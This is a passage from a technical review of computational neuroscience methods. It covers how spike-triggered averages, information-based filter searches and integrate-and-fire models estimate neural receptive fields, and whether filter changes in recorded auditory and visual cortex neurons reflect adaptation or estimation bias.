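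Sharpee and colleagues suggest that if the most informative direction changes with the inputs, one can interpret the change as adaptation. This holds only if the search had enough data and the right number of filters, and the inputs covered the relevant directions.

### Histogram bins and spike counts

Williamson, Sahani and Pillow (2015) proved in *The Equivalence of Information-Theoretic and Likelihood-Based Methods for Neural Dimensionality Reduction* that maximising information gives exactly the maximum-likelihood fit of a linear-nonlinear model with Poisson spiking, in which g is constant within each histogram bin. This holds for any amount of data.

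Each bin is therefore a parameter of g, and too many bins lead to overfitting. In one simulation by Williamson and colleagues, with a two-dimensional input, an 80-bin histogram overestimated the peak information by a factor of more than 1.5. Too few bins also cause errors, because they can't follow the shape of g. The best number depends on the amount of data, and Williamson and colleagues recommend choosing it by cross-validation, which tests each choice on data left out of the fit.

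The search can also fail when spike counts don't follow the Poisson distribution it assumes. Williamson and colleagues describe a neuron that almost always emits one spike when w·x is very negative, and either zero or two spikes, with equal probability, when it is very positive. The average count is the same throughout, so the information per spike is zero in every direction and the search never finds the filter. A version that treats zero, one and two spikes as separate responses finds it. A network unit with a fixed activation function has no such hidden variability. For a ReLU unit, one can use the activations as weights in the second histogram and run the same search.

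The information search may still end on a local peak. Meyer and colleagues avoid this by training a linear classifier to separate the inputs that evoked spikes from those that didn't, and using its weights as the filter. This fit has a single optimum, but it assumes a noisy threshold. They simulated 150 neurons, with several shapes of g, responding to four minutes of speech. The classifier and the information search both reached a mean correlation of about 0.93 with the true filters. With less speech, the classifier's accuracy fell more slowly than the search's.

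### When there is more than one filter

Sharpee and colleagues also simulated a complex cell with two filters. It fired when the output of either filter was large, whether positive or negative, so its spike-triggered average was zero. The best single direction captured only about 60% of the information per spike, and pixels in photographs are so strongly correlated that a random direction had a good chance of capturing as much. Capturing a high share of the information is therefore weak evidence that a direction is one of the cell's filters.

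Searching for two directions at once captured about 90% of the information, the same as the true pair of filters to within the error. The plane they spanned was close to the true plane, with a similarity of 0.82 ± 0.07 (1 means identical). To decide when to stop adding directions, the researchers compare the captured information with the total. They estimate the total separately by presenting the same inputs many times and measuring how the firing rate varies.

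Searching for too few directions misses filters, and it can also give an estimate that isn't a mixture of the real ones. Suppose a cell has two filters and we look for one. With correlated natural inputs, a direction outside the relevant subspace may help predict the output of the missing filter, and the estimate will then include some of that direction. This can't happen with uncorrelated Gaussian inputs.

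Finding the filters one after another has a similar weakness. *Analyzing multicomponent receptive fields from neural responses to natural stimuli* compares this approach with finding them jointly, using 47 neurons from primary visual cortex. Three filters found together explained significantly more information about new responses than three found in sequence.

However, joint searches quickly become impractical as filters are added. With 25 bins along each axis, two filters need a histogram of 625 cells and four need 390,625. Williamson and colleagues knew of no practical case in which the method had recovered more than three filters, whereas some neurons in primary visual cortex appear to be sensitive to as many as 15 dimensions. Models that restrict the shape of g can handle more filters. In *Second Order Dimensionality Reduction Using Minimum and Maximum Mutual Information Models*, Fitzgerald,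 Rowekamp and colleagues (2011) proposed information-based extensions of spike-triggered covariance that limit the model to second-order statistics, which lets them accept non-Gaussian inputs and any number of dimensions.

### Paninski's divergence estimator

Mutual information is one of a family of measures, called φ-divergences, of how far two distributions differ. Paninski independently proposed an estimator that can use any smooth member of the family, and chose one that is easier to compute:

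M(v) = Var[P(spike | v·x)] / [P(spike) P(no spike)]

This is the share of the variance in spiking that the projection onto v explains. It is 1 along the filter of a noiseless threshold cell and 0 along a direction unrelated to the firing rate. As with mutual information, the true filter maximizes it under any probe distribution.

Paninski proved that the estimate converges to w if the firing probability varies with w·x, the inputs have a nonzero density throughout the input space, and the kernel that smooths the estimated probabilities narrows slowly enough as data accumulate. The error of the basic version shrinks at best as N^(−1/3) for a smooth g and N^(−1/4) for a step. A standard correction, which recomputes the estimate with each sample left out in turn, restores the usual N^(−1/2) rate when g is smooth enough.

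In a simulation with 200 inputs spread uniformly over a ten-dimensional cube and a quadratic g, the new estimator was far more accurate than spike-triggered covariance. In a smaller test, with 80 inputs of three-dimensional Gaussian white noise, it was slightly more accurate than the spike-triggered average, even though the average has no bias for such inputs.

The condition on the density matters in practice. In the earlier example, the unit reads only the first pixel, and whitening gives the wrong filter for the four inputs. Any direction that separates (3, 1) from the other three inputs gives 2 bits of information, so maximizing information cannot single out the true filter. None of the inputs combines a first pixel at 3 with a dark second pixel. Photographs have the same problem on a larger scale because they leave out many combinations of pixel values.

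### The score-weighted average

If we know the density of the inputs, we can correct the average directly and avoid a search. The correction replaces each input x in the average with −∇log p(x), a vector that statisticians call the score. The result is

E[−f(x) ∇log p(x)] = E[∇f(x)]

Because p∇log p = ∇p, the integration by parts that gave the Gaussian identity also works here, provided f(x)p(x) goes to zero far from the origin. *On Stein's Identity and Near-Optimal Estimation in High-dimensional Index Models* (Yang, Balasubramanian and Liu, 2017) states the identity for a differentiable density and a continuous response whose gradient has a finite mean. For Gaussian inputs with covariance C, the score is C⁻¹x, and the identity reduces to the whitened average.

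For a one-filter unit, the mean gradient is E[g′(w·x)] w. The score-weighted average therefore points along w under any smooth density that meets these conditions, even if the inputs are asymmetric or correlated. The estimate fails only if the mean slope E[g′(w·x)] is zero, as it is for a squaring cell when the input distribution is symmetric about zero.

As an example of the correction, suppose two pixels vary independently, each with density ½exp(−|x|), which has exponential tails much like those of the speech amplitudes. The score of each pixel is its sign, +1 or −1. (The density has a kink at zero, but it is continuous, which is enough for the integration by parts.) Take a ReLU unit with weights (2, 1) and a bias of −6, which 3.3% of the inputs activate. The ordinary average, E[x f(x)], is (0.288, 0.084), at 16° from the first axis. The true filter lies at 27°, and whitening can't help,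 because the inputs are already white. Replacing each pixel value with its sign in this average gives (0.066, 0.033), which has the correct 2 to 1 ratio. The ordinary average gives too much weight to rare large values of the first pixel, whereas the score gives every positive value the same weight.

The idea came from economics. *Consistent Estimation of Scaled Coefficients* (Stoker, 1986) used scores to estimate the weights of a one-filter model up to scale when the function g is unknown. The method's main weakness is that it requires knowing the input density p. *Semiparametric Estimation of Index Coefficients* (Powell, Stock and Stoker, 1989) instead estimated the density from the data with smoothing kernels and weighted the gradient by the density. This works with a handful of variables, but kernel estimates become unusable well below 900 pixels.

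Yang and colleagues assume a known density, and argue that one could fit it to inputs alone. Even with a known density, the score may be harder to average than the inputs, because for some well-behaved distributions it has heavy tails and a few samples can dominate the estimate. To limit this, their method cuts off the extreme values, which adds a little bias.

An experimenter who designs the noise knows its density p and can calculate the score exactly, unless the noise takes only a few values, as binary noise does, and so has no density to differentiate. For natural images, nobody has an exact formula for p, and a wrong density gives a wrong correction. For example, the whitened average is the score-weighted average for inputs assumed to be Gaussian, and it gave a projection of 0.14 for the model simple cell.

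## How input variance changes the average of a fixed spiking neuron

Gaussian white noise lacks the correlations and heavy tails that make natural inputs hard to correct for. With this noise as input, the average for a one-filter cell is σ²E[g′]w. As Hong, Lundstrom and Fairhall (2008) note in *Intrinsic Gain Modulation and Adaptive Neural Coding*, raising the input standard deviation σ should therefore change the average's size but not its shape.

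Even very simple models of a spiking neuron do not follow this prediction. Their spikes come from a voltage that builds up over time and drops back after each spike, so the response does not depend on the input through a single projection w·x. The input is a noisy electric current injected into the cell. The components of x are the current at successive moments before a spike, and a filter assigns a weight to each moment. The cell's parameters stay fixed, so it does not adapt.

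### Three integrate-and-fire models

Integrate-and-fire models replace a neuron's many ion channels with one equation for the voltage v across its membrane:

τ dv/dt = −v + h(v) + s(t)

Here s(t) is the input current and −v is a leak that pulls the voltage back to its resting value, 0. If nothing else acts on the voltage, the effect of a brief input fades as exp(−t/τ), where τ is the membrane time constant, often around 10 milliseconds. The function h(v) is an extra current that helps to generate spikes. When v reaches a set value, the model counts a spike and moves v to a reset value. Three versions are common:

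- The leaky model has h(v) = 0 and spikes as soon as v reaches a threshold.
- The quadratic model has h(v) = αv².
- The exponential model has h(v) = Δ exp((v − V\*)/Δ), where V\* sets the voltage at which the current turns on and Δ sets how abruptly it does so.

The leaky model needs an imposed threshold. In the other two models, h(v) exceeds the leak above a certain voltage, called the dynamical threshold. Without further input, v falls back to rest if it is below this threshold, but if it is above, it keeps rising until it is reset at the peak of the spike.

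Famulare and Fairhall chose α = 1, Δ = 0.1 and V\* = 0.77, which puts rest at 0 and the dynamical threshold at 1 in both models. Halfway to threshold, at v = 0.5, the quadratic current cancels half of the leak, while the exponential current cancels only about 1% of it. The exponential neuron is therefore almost linear until just before it spikes.

### The simulated averages

For each value of σ, Famulare and Fairhall simulated both models in time steps of τ/200 until they had 200,000 spikes, then averaged the current before each spike. They defined the spike time as the last upward crossing of the dynamical threshold, not the peak. The delay between the two varies from spike to spike, which would blur an average aligned to the peak.

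At large σ, both averages decay roughly exponentially going back in time from the spike. They decay faster as σ grows, so an experimenter would conclude that the cell integrates its input over a shorter time. At very small σ, the average instead rises to a peak well before the spike and then falls. All the averages also step up sharply at the moment of the spike.

The early peak has a simple explanation. When the noise is very weak, nearly all spikes follow the least improbable route from rest to threshold. For a voltage that obeys an equation of this kind, that route is the path by which v would slide back to rest, run in reverse. The input has to cancel the downward pull v − h(v) and supply an equal upward push, so it must be

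s = 2(v − h(v))

In the leaky model, this current grows all the way to threshold. In the quadratic model it is 2(v − v²), which peaks when the voltage is halfway to threshold and falls to zero at threshold, because by then the cell's own current drives the spike. With Famulare and Fairhall's parameters, the exponential model's peak comes later, at v = 0.77. This route to threshold does not depend on σ, but the averages do, because stronger noise produces spikes by many other routes.

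### Replacing the neuron with a linear one

An exponential average is what a linear neuron would give. Famulare and Fairhall therefore look for the linear equation that best stands in for the nonlinear one at each σ, a technique called stochastic linearisation:

τ dv/dt = −k_σ v + c_σ + s(t)

The number k_σ is the effective leak and c_σ is a constant current. This model has no spike and no reset, and a spike time is simply an upward crossing of threshold. Its average follows in two steps. The noisy linear process looks the same forwards and backwards in time, so going back from the crossing, the mean voltage relaxes from threshold to its resting value c_σ/k_σ with time constant τ/k_σ. Putting this mean voltage into the equation gives the mean current at a time t before the crossing:

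s̄(t) = 2k_σ (V − c_σ/k_σ) exp(−k_σ t/τ)

where V is the threshold. Half of this current raises the voltage, and the other half makes up for the leak. A larger effective leak therefore gives an average that decays faster.

To choose k_σ, one has to know which voltages the neuron visits. Famulare and Fairhall get this from the Fokker–Planck equation, which keeps account of probability as the leak and the spike current move it, noise spreads it out, and each spike takes it from the peak and puts it back at the reset voltage. Its steady solution is

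p(v) = (2Rτ/σ²) exp(−2E(v)/σ²) × ∫ exp(2E(v′)/σ²) dv′

where R is the mean firing rate and the integral runs from v, or from the reset voltage if that is higher, up to the peak of the spike. The function E(v) = v²/2 − H(v) is an energy whose downhill slope is the force −v + h(v), so H is the integral of h. The exponential factor in front describes how the voltage would spread out in this energy landscape if it never escaped. The integral describes the loss through spiking.

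### Two ways to fit the effective leak

The linear model also has an energy, k_σv²/2 − c_σv. One criterion is to choose the k_σ and c_σ that minimise the squared difference between the two energies, averaged over the neuron's subthreshold voltages. Spiking affects this fit only by changing how often each voltage occurs.

The other criterion ignores the forces and compares distributions. It minimises the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, between the neuron's voltages below threshold and those of the linear model. The solution only requires matching the mean and variance:

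k_σ = σ²/(2 Var[v]), c_σ = k_σ E[v]

As σ goes to zero, both criteria give k_σ = 1, the ordinary leak at rest. At larger σ they give different values, and each criterion fits a different neuron.

For the quadratic neuron, the energy criterion gives roughly the right decay time at every σ and the right amplitude at high σ. The divergence criterion also gives qualitatively correct decay times, but its amplitudes are much too large because it places the linear model's resting voltage too far below threshold. The energy criterion's success suggests that the average changes with σ mainly because of the shape of the force curve below threshold. The force, −v + v², gets steeper as the voltage falls. Its local leak, 1 − 2v, is 0 halfway to threshold, 1 at rest and 3 at v = −1. Strong noise pushes the voltage far below rest, while spikes cut short its excursions above rest. The neuron then spends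 much of its time where the leak is large, which shortens its average.

For the exponential neuron, the energy criterion gives k_σ ≈ 1 at every σ because there is hardly any curvature below threshold. It therefore predicts no change, which contradicts the simulations. The divergence criterion agrees qualitatively with the simulated averages. If the neuron never spiked, its voltage would have a variance of σ²/2, and the formula would give k_σ = 1. Spikes remove the voltages above threshold, which reduces the variance and increases the effective leak.

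The theory doesn't determine in advance which criterion to use, so this diagnosis depends partly on which one fits. It is more convincing for the exponential neuron, where the near-linear force already rules out the alternative. A linear model also can't reproduce the early peak at small σ, because its average is always exponential apart from the step at the spike.

A later calculation with a third criterion supports the same division. Famulare and Fairhall (2011), in *Adaptive probabilistic neural coding from deterministic spiking neurons*, look for the exponential filter whose output correlates best with the voltage. For the leaky neuron they get

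k_σ = 1 + (V − V_r) τR (V − E[v]) / Var[v]

where V_r is the reset voltage. The added term is always positive and comes entirely from the reset. For the exponential neuron, a further term appears that depends on h(v) below threshold. At small σ it lowers the effective leak, which lengthens the filter. It is close to zero once σ is comparable to the distance from rest to threshold, and the reset then dominates.

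The leaky neuron's effective leak has an upper limit. When σ is very large, the distance from rest to threshold becomes negligible, and the voltages below threshold follow half of a bell curve. Half a bell curve has 1 − 2/π, or 36%, of the variance of the whole. Both the divergence formula and the 2011 formula then give k_σ = π/(π − 2) ≈ 2.75, so a cell with a time constant of 10 milliseconds would appear to have one of 3.6 milliseconds. The simulated average shortens more than this exponential approximation does, but it also settles into a fixed shape.

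The estimated nonlinearity changes along with the filter. At small σ, the recovered function g has a fixed threshold at about 1.4 times the distance from rest to spike threshold. At large σ, the threshold of g is about 0.8σ, and g keeps the same shape when plotted against the filter output divided by σ. This rescaling occurs here in a neuron with only one equation and a reset, although physiologists, who call it contrast gain control, often attribute it to adaptation. Paninski, Lau and Reyes, in *Noise-driven adaptation*, saw a similar rescaling in rat cortical neurons when they varied the standard deviation of an injected current.

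### How a reset cuts off the filter

The leaky neuron shows exactly what a reset does to the average. Agüera y Arcas and Fairhall simulated one with a time constant of 10 milliseconds. After each spike the voltage returns to zero, whatever the input was before, so current that arrived before the last spike cannot contribute to the next one. If the last spike came a time T ago, the weight on the input at a time t in the past is

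exp(−t/τ) for t < T, and 0 for t > T

A spike that comes 30 milliseconds after the last one depends on a filter with 95% of the full exponential's weight, compared with only 39% for a spike that comes after 5 milliseconds.

The spike-triggered average mixes these truncated filters in proportion to how often each interval occurs, and it also picks up some of the input that led to earlier spikes. Noise with a larger σ brings the voltage to threshold sooner and changes the intervals, so the mixture changes too. Agüera y Arcas and Fairhall conclude that this "adaptation" happens without any change in the neuron's state. Spike-triggered covariance doesn't solve the problem. Truncated exponentials of every length together span the whole stimulus space, so the analysis returned more significant axes as the number of spikes grew, and none of them was the exponential filter.

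To fix this, they use only isolated spikes, which follow at least 75 milliseconds of silence. By then, the truncation has almost no effect. But requiring silence also excludes any current strong enough to cause a spike during those 75 milliseconds. This shifts the average over isolated spikes downward, and it still doesn't match the filter. The covariance matrix also contains wave-like patterns associated with the silence, mixed with those associated with the spike.

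They separated the two kinds of pattern by looking at the period from 65 to 45 milliseconds before the spike. The true filter has decayed to 1% of its peak by then, so a pattern tied to the spike should have almost no energy there, while one tied to the silence should have plenty. Only two patterns passed this test, the exponential filter with the correct time constant and a pattern that came from the conditions that the voltage must cross threshold from below and must not have crossed it already.

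The neuron has a fixed feature, which one can recover with enough data. Agüera y Arcas and Fairhall simulated up to millions of spikes, but saw the important effects after about 10,000. They demonstrated the recovery for one set of parameters and report that other choices give qualitatively similar results. The method works best when σ is small, because strong noise leaves few isolated spikes.

Pillow and Simoncelli (2003), in *Biases in white noise analysis due to non-Poisson spike generation*, keep all the spikes and use an estimator that accounts for the reset. Their model cell filters the stimulus and feeds the result to a leaky integrate-and-fire stage. At every spike, the voltage equals the threshold and is also a weighted sum of the stimulus since the last spike, with the unknown filter values as coefficients. Each spike therefore gives one linear equation for the filter, and least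 squares solves the equations together. A search over the time constant τ finds the value that leaves the smallest error. With about 2,000 simulated spikes, this method recovered a filter of 32 time steps that the spike-triggered average had distorted. For a monkey retinal cell, the estimated filter was nearly the same at two contrasts, but the fitted time constant of the spiking stage fell from 19.1 to 6.5 milliseconds.

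The effect of the reset should disappear when spikes are rare. *Stimulus-dependent correlations in threshold-crossing spiking neurons* (2009) compares a leaky integrate-and-fire neuron with a model that has the same dynamics below threshold but no reset. The two models have similar averages when the threshold is high but different ones when it is low.

At high variance, the shorter spike-triggered average is the better summary of the cell if the model ignores spike history. Famulare and Fairhall tested how well different filters predict the leaky neuron's spikes in a model with one filter and no memory of earlier spikes. The membrane's own exponential filter predicts best when σ is below about 0.6, in units of the distance from rest to threshold, and the spike-triggered average, which changes with σ, predicts best above that. A model that includes spike history needs only one filter, which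 is the same at every σ.

### An exact result for a cell without a leak

In *The Spike-Triggered Average of the Integrate-and-Fire Cell...*, Paninski (2006) calculates the exact average for a neuron that integrates its input without leak. The voltage is a random walk that starts at the reset value and may drift upward at a constant rate. Because the cell weights all input since its last spike equally, one might expect the average to be flat.

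Paninski first fixes the interval between two spikes and finds the mean voltage in between. With almost no noise, it is a straight line from reset to threshold. With more noise, the line sags by an amount proportional to σ. At a short time u before the spike, the mean voltage is approximately

V − σ√(8u/π)

The sag arises because a path that noise carries above threshold early has already ended in a spike, so only lower paths remain in the average. If the interval, the distance from reset to threshold and σ are all 1, then at u = 0.01 the straight line has reached 0.99, but the mean voltage is only about 0.84. The mean voltage rises the remaining 0.16 or so in the last hundredth of the interval.

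The mean input is the slope of this curve minus the constant drift, so it rises steeply towards the spike, as σ√(2/(πu)). Close to the spike, it doesn't depend on the reset voltage, the drift or whether the cell has a leak. This part of the average contains information about the noise and the existence of a threshold, but almost none about the cell's other parameters.

The average also depends on the time step of the noise. When Paninski shortened it, the average narrowed in proportion and did not converge to a limiting shape. Noise that has been smoothed by a filter, and so varies more slowly, does give a stable average. The average therefore depends on the probe's bandwidth as well as its variance, even though every version of the noise is Gaussian.

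Paninski gets the full average by combining the curves for all intervals, weighted by how often each occurs. These weights also depend on σ. *Noise Adaptation in Integrate-and-Fire Neurons* proves that the long-run firing rate of a non-leaky cell doesn't depend on the noise level, so the mean interval stays the same. But the spread of the intervals around that mean grows with σ, so the full average can change even when the firing rate doesn't.

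### A curved threshold

*Single neuron computation* excludes the effect of the reset by assuming that the last spike was long ago. The average can still change with σ, for two reasons.

One is the direction of the crossing. Suppose the cell has a single filter f₀ and spikes whenever its output rises through a threshold θ. At every spike the output equals θ, so the average always has the same component θ along f₀. But the output must also be rising, and it rises faster when the noise is stronger. The average is

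θf₀ + bσf₁

where f₁ is the normalised time derivative of f₀ and b is a constant close to 1. When σ is much larger than θ, the derivative dominates, and a cell that integrates its input can look like one that detects changes.

The other reason is the shape of the threshold. Real neurons have slower variables besides the voltage, such as the state of their potassium channels, and whether a spike follows depends on these too. In a model with one such variable, the threshold is a curve in a plane. To make the calculation tractable, *Single neuron computation* replaces the curve with two straight segments. One lies at a distance θ_f from rest along the filter f, and the other at a distance θ_g along the filter g. Each segment has its own average, and the overall average weights them by how often the noise crosses each. The weight of the g segment relative to the f segment is

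exp((θ_f² − θ_g²)/2σ²)

When θ_f = 1 and θ_g = 2, the farther segment supplies 0.25% of the average at σ = 0.5, so the cell appears to have only one feature, f. The farther segment's share rises to 18% at σ = 1 and 46% at σ = 3, although the threshold and both filters stay the same.

The relevant subspace does not change either. The average rotates within the plane of the filters, and spike-triggered covariance can recover that plane if the noise is strong enough to reach both segments. In the simulations, the weakest noise revealed only part of the structure. A more realistic model, a two-variable simplification of the Hodgkin–Huxley equations for sodium and potassium channels, behaved similarly with about two million spikes. Its inputs crossed the threshold mostly on one side under weak noise and on both sides under strong noise. At high variance, the covariance axes in this model also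 picked up effects of multiple spikes, so the geometry was not the only influence.

Hong and colleagues turned this idea into a test of whether a fixed model can account for the changes. If a cell's parameters don't depend on the input, then by the Gaussian identity the spike-triggered average, summed over time, must equal σ²/R times the slope of the firing rate R against the mean current. A similar relation connects the covariance to how R changes with σ². An experimenter can measure both sides of each relation separately. Hong and colleagues did this for two versions of the Hodgkin–Huxley model with about 100,000 spikes per condition, and the relations held. They kept the firing rate below 10 spikes per second, so the test provides little evidence about cells in which spike history matters.

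For a cell with one filter, the relations reduce to a diffusion equation:

∂R/∂σ² = (1/2w̄²) ∂²R/∂I₀²

where I₀ is the mean current and w̄ is the sum of the filter's weights. More noise can then raise the firing rate only where the curve of R against I₀ bends upward. One of the two models had lower sodium and higher potassium conductance than the standard one, and its curves mostly bent downward, yet its firing rate kept rising with the noise. No one-filter model can describe it, and one can tell this from firing rates alone.

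### What needs time, and what needs only a nonlinearity

These mechanisms have different requirements:

| Why the average changes with σ | Needs time | Needs a spike or reset |
|---|---|---|
| Spikes cut off the effect of earlier input | yes | yes |
| Paths that crossed threshold early have already ended | yes | yes |
| The threshold must be crossed from below | yes | a crossing, but no reset |
| The noise samples a different part of a curved force | only to build up the voltage | no |
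| The noise reaches more of a curved threshold | no | no |

A network unit without memory has no last spike and no direction of crossing, so it can't show the effects in the first three rows, which include the main cause of the change in the leaky and exponential neurons. It can still show the effect of sampling a curved function over a different range, which requires neither time nor spikes. The unit that adds two ReLUs with thresholds at 0 and 3 is a static version of the two-segment threshold.

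A nonlinearity alone isn't enough, though. An expansion in *Single neuron computation* shows what else is necessary. Write the response as a power series in the inputs, and let aᵢ be its first derivatives and bᵢⱼₖ its third derivatives at zero. Up to third order, the i-th component of the average is proportional to

aᵢ + (σ²/2) Σⱼ bᵢⱼⱼ

For a one-filter unit, both terms point along w, so changing σ only rescales the sum. With several filters, the terms generally point in different directions, and the average turns from one towards the other as σ grows. For example, f(x) = x₁ + x₂ + x₁³ gives an average along (1 + 3σ², 1), so the first input seems to matter about as much as the second at σ = 0.1 and four times as much at σ = 1.

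The quadratic neuron is more like these static cases than one might expect of a spiking neuron. Each time step of the simulation applies the same nonlinear function to the previous voltage and adds new input. One membrane time constant spans 200 steps, so the voltage is the output of 200 successive nonlinear stages, much like the activation of a unit deep in a network. No single filter describes how the voltage depends on the input, even between spikes, when no reset occurs.

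## Recorded neurons: a changing cell or a changing estimate

In a simulation, one can fix a neuron's parameters and test whether its estimated filter still changes with the stimuli, but nobody can do this with a living cell. So when a recorded neuron gives different filters for two sets of stimuli, physiologists disagree about why. Some think the cell has adapted, changing in a way that helps it encode the new inputs. Others answer that an unchanging nonlinear cell would also give two filters.

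### Why a cell might change, and why it need not

The case for adaptation draws on the efficient coding hypothesis, according to which sensory neurons transmit as much information as they can with limited resources. Sharpee, Sugihara and colleagues (2006), in *Adaptive Filtering Enhances Information Transmission in Visual Cortex*, work out what this implies for a cell that moves from one set of Gaussian inputs, A, to another, B. Let P(k) be the amplitude of the inputs at spatial frequency k, which is low for coarse patterns and high for fine ones. Let L(k) be the filter's sensitivity at that frequency. If the cell already encodes A as well as possible, it can do equally well with B by changing its filter so that

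L_A(k) P_A(k) = L_B(k) P_B(k)

The filter's output then has the same statistics as before, so the nonlinear function g can stay the same. For example, if coarse patterns are four times as strong in B, the cell should become a quarter as sensitive to them. *Understanding Auditory Spectro-Temporal Receptive Fields and Their Changes with Input Statistics* applies efficient coding to hearing.

However, a cell can appear to make such an adjustment without changing. Suppose its filter output is Gaussian with standard deviation σ, and its response to that output follows a fixed S-shaped curve, the cumulative normal distribution. The best straight-line fit to the response then has a slope of 0.40/√(1 + σ²). When σ falls from 3 to 1, the slope rises from 0.13 to 0.28 because more of the inputs fall on the steep middle of the curve. This rise could be mistaken for the cell doubling its sensitivity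 to compensate for weaker inputs.

Borst, Flanagin and Sompolinsky called this kind of effect "adaptation without parameter change" in 2005. They showed that the gain of a standard model of fly motion detection falls when the velocity fluctuates more, even though the model's parameters stay fixed. In 2007, Gaudry and Reinagel reproduced contrast adaptation in the lateral geniculate nucleus, the relay between eye and cortex, with a model that does not adapt.

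The shape of a cell's filter can also appear to change even when the cell has not, because with non-Gaussian inputs even a whitened average can give weight to pixels that the cell ignores.

### Vocalisations and ripples in auditory cortex

An auditory neuron's filter is called a spectro-temporal receptive field, and it has a weight for every combination of sound frequency and delay. Laudanski, Edeline and Huetz (2012), in *Differences between Spectro-Temporal Receptive Fields Derived from Artificial and Natural Stimuli*, measured two such fields for each of 92 neurons in the auditory cortex of anaesthetised guinea pigs, one from nine recordings of guinea pig calls and one from nine ripples, which are synthetic sounds whose energy rises and falls across both time and frequency. Each sound lasted about two seconds, and the animals heard it 20 times. The two sets of sounds had similar average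 spectra, the same average level and the same range of modulations.

Both fields were statistically significant in 42 neurons. A similarity index between the two fields, which is 1 for identical fields and 0 for unrelated ones, averaged 0.15. The peak of each field fell on an excitatory part of the other in only 13 of the 42 neurons.

To find out how much of this mismatch came from the stimuli and the estimation, Laudanski and colleagues simulated 42 linear neurons with Poisson spiking, matched their firing rates and reliability to the recordings, and analysed the simulated spikes in the same way. The mean similarity was 0.62, so limited data and the smoothing used in the estimation explain only part of it.

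But this control can't distinguish adaptation from a fixed nonlinearity. Whitening gives unbiased estimates for linear cells, so the gap between 0.62 and 0.15 shows that the real neurons are not linear. Laudanski and colleagues mainly interpret it this way too. The calls had a higher contrast than the ripples (0.69 versus 0.45), so the two stimulus sets sampled different parts of the neurons' response function.

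The researchers also tested one suspected nonlinearity, the rapid bursts of spikes that cortical cells produce. Removing them lowered the similarity from 0.15 to 0.10, so bursts can't be why it was low.

Each field predicted responses to its own kind of sound better than the other field did. For calls, the correlation between predicted and measured responses was 0.30 with the field from calls and 0.12 with the field from ripples. For ripples, it was 0.17 with the field from ripples and 0.08 with the field from calls. Sharpee and colleagues mention similar results from several groups, including David, Vinje and Gallant in 2004, and take them to suggest that at least some of the differences between filters are genuine. This inference is weak because a linear fit minimises the error on the inputs used to fit it. With enough data, it will predict responses to those inputs better than a fit from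 other inputs whenever the cell is nonlinear, even if the cell never changes.

*Input-Specific Gain Modulation by Local Sensory Context Shapes Cortical and Thalamic Responses* reports that linear fields capture less than half of the reliable variation in primary auditory cortex's responses to complex sounds, which leaves plenty of room for such nonlinearity. Estimates from similar stimuli can still agree. *Stimulus-invariant processing and spectrotemporal reverse correlation in primary auditory cortex* reports very similar fields for different synthetic sounds in ferrets.

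### Natural scenes and noise in visual cortex

If a linear fit is too simple, one can fit a richer model to the responses to both stimulus sets. Almasi, Meffin and colleagues (2020) did this for cells in cats in *How stimulus statistics affect the receptive fields of cells in primary visual cortex*. They showed Gaussian white noise and natural scenes with the same overall contrast, and used a model that can find several filters per cell and the nonlinear functions that combine their outputs. The model found about twice as many filters with natural scenes as with noise. The cells mostly fired more to natural scenes, but the higher firing did not account for the extra filters.

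The contrast of the specific features that the filters pick out did account for them. Stimuli with the same pixel contrast can differ in contrast along a filter. For example, a filter of unit length might weight three neighbouring pixels equally, each with variance 1. For white noise, the standard deviation of the filter's output is 1. If neighbours have a correlation of 0.8 and the end pixels one of 0.64, as in the earlier example, the standard deviation is 1.58. A mechanism with a threshold of 3 then responds to 2.9% of Gaussian inputs instead of 0.13%, which makes it much easier to detect.

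Almasi and colleagues controlled for feature contrast and found that it explained the difference in the number of filters. This suggests that each cell has a fixed set of filters, some of which noise rarely activates. *How stimulus statistics affect the receptive fields of V1 cells*, a related preprint, instead attributes the extra filters to "a change in coding" in its abstract. If the range of feature contrast is enough to explain the result, the cells' coding need not have changed.

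Sharpee and colleagues had earlier compared noise with natural scenes in 40 simple cells of anaesthetised cats. They filmed the natural scenes in a wood with a hand-held camera and matched the noise to them in mean luminance and contrast. Each sequence lasted about nine minutes. They estimated the filters by maximising information, to remove the known bias of the whitened average.

Some of the apparent change was bias, since in all 40 cells the whitened average from natural scenes differed more from the noise filter than the information-based estimate did. But the remaining difference was still statistically significant in every cell. The main change was in sensitivity to coarse patterns, and its direction matched the efficient coding prediction. For slowly changing patterns, natural scenes contain more coarse structure than the noise, and the cells were less sensitive to that structure during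 natural scenes. For patterns that flickered at 10 Hz, the noise had more power and the effect reversed. The filters did not change at middle and high spatial frequencies, although the formula predicts that they should have. Preferred orientation did not shift systematically.

The researchers then tested each filter on the other stimulus set. Each carried substantially less information about those responses than about responses to the set used to estimate it. They calculated the information from held-out data, and a simulated cell with one fixed filter did not show this drop.

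This rules out a fixed cell with a single filter, but not a fixed cell with several filters. The cells evidently had several, since the best single filter captured only about 35% of the information in a spike. Sharpee and colleagues acknowledge that the best single filter for such a cell may depend on the inputs.

### What happens after a switch

Timing can help distinguish a changing cell from a changing estimate. The filters estimated for these cells covered only about a tenth of a second of input. If a cell's response depends only on such a short stretch of input, the way it responds should settle almost immediately after the stimulus set changes. A cell that adapts may take longer.

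Estimating a filter takes about five minutes of data, which is too slow to follow most adaptation. Sharpee and colleagues therefore estimated one filter from the second half of the natural scenes, after the cells had time to adapt, and held it fixed. They measured how much information its output carried about the spikes in successive periods of about half a minute or a minute. This measure tracks how closely the cell's behaviour in each period matches the adapted filter.

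Averaged over 45 cells, the information rose during the first half of the natural scenes with a time constant of 42 ± 9 seconds. During noise, it fell with a time constant of 22 ± 2 minutes. The recordings appeared stable, judging by the firing rates, and a general drift in their quality would not explain why the information rose with one stimulus and fell with the other.

This is much better evidence for adaptation than a difference between two filters, but most individual cells showed no significant trend, and the filter estimated from noise showed none even in the average. The time constant for noise is also more than twice as long as the noise sequence, so its value depends heavily on assuming that the decay is exponential.

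Adaptation can be much faster. In *Contrast Gain Control in Auditory Cortex* (2011), Rabinowitz, Willmore and colleagues played ferrets a new random chord every 25 milliseconds. The level of each tone varied independently around a mean of 40 decibels. The standard deviation, which set the contrast, was 2.9, 5.8 or 8.7 decibels. Changing the contrast barely affected the shape of the receptive fields. Of 261 units, 223 kept the same best frequency, and only 12 showed evidence of a shift.

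The median gain rose by a factor of 2.01 when the standard deviation fell from 8.7 to 2.9 decibels, and by a factor of 1.34 when it fell from 8.7 to 5.8 decibels. Full compensation would have required factors of 3 and 1.5.

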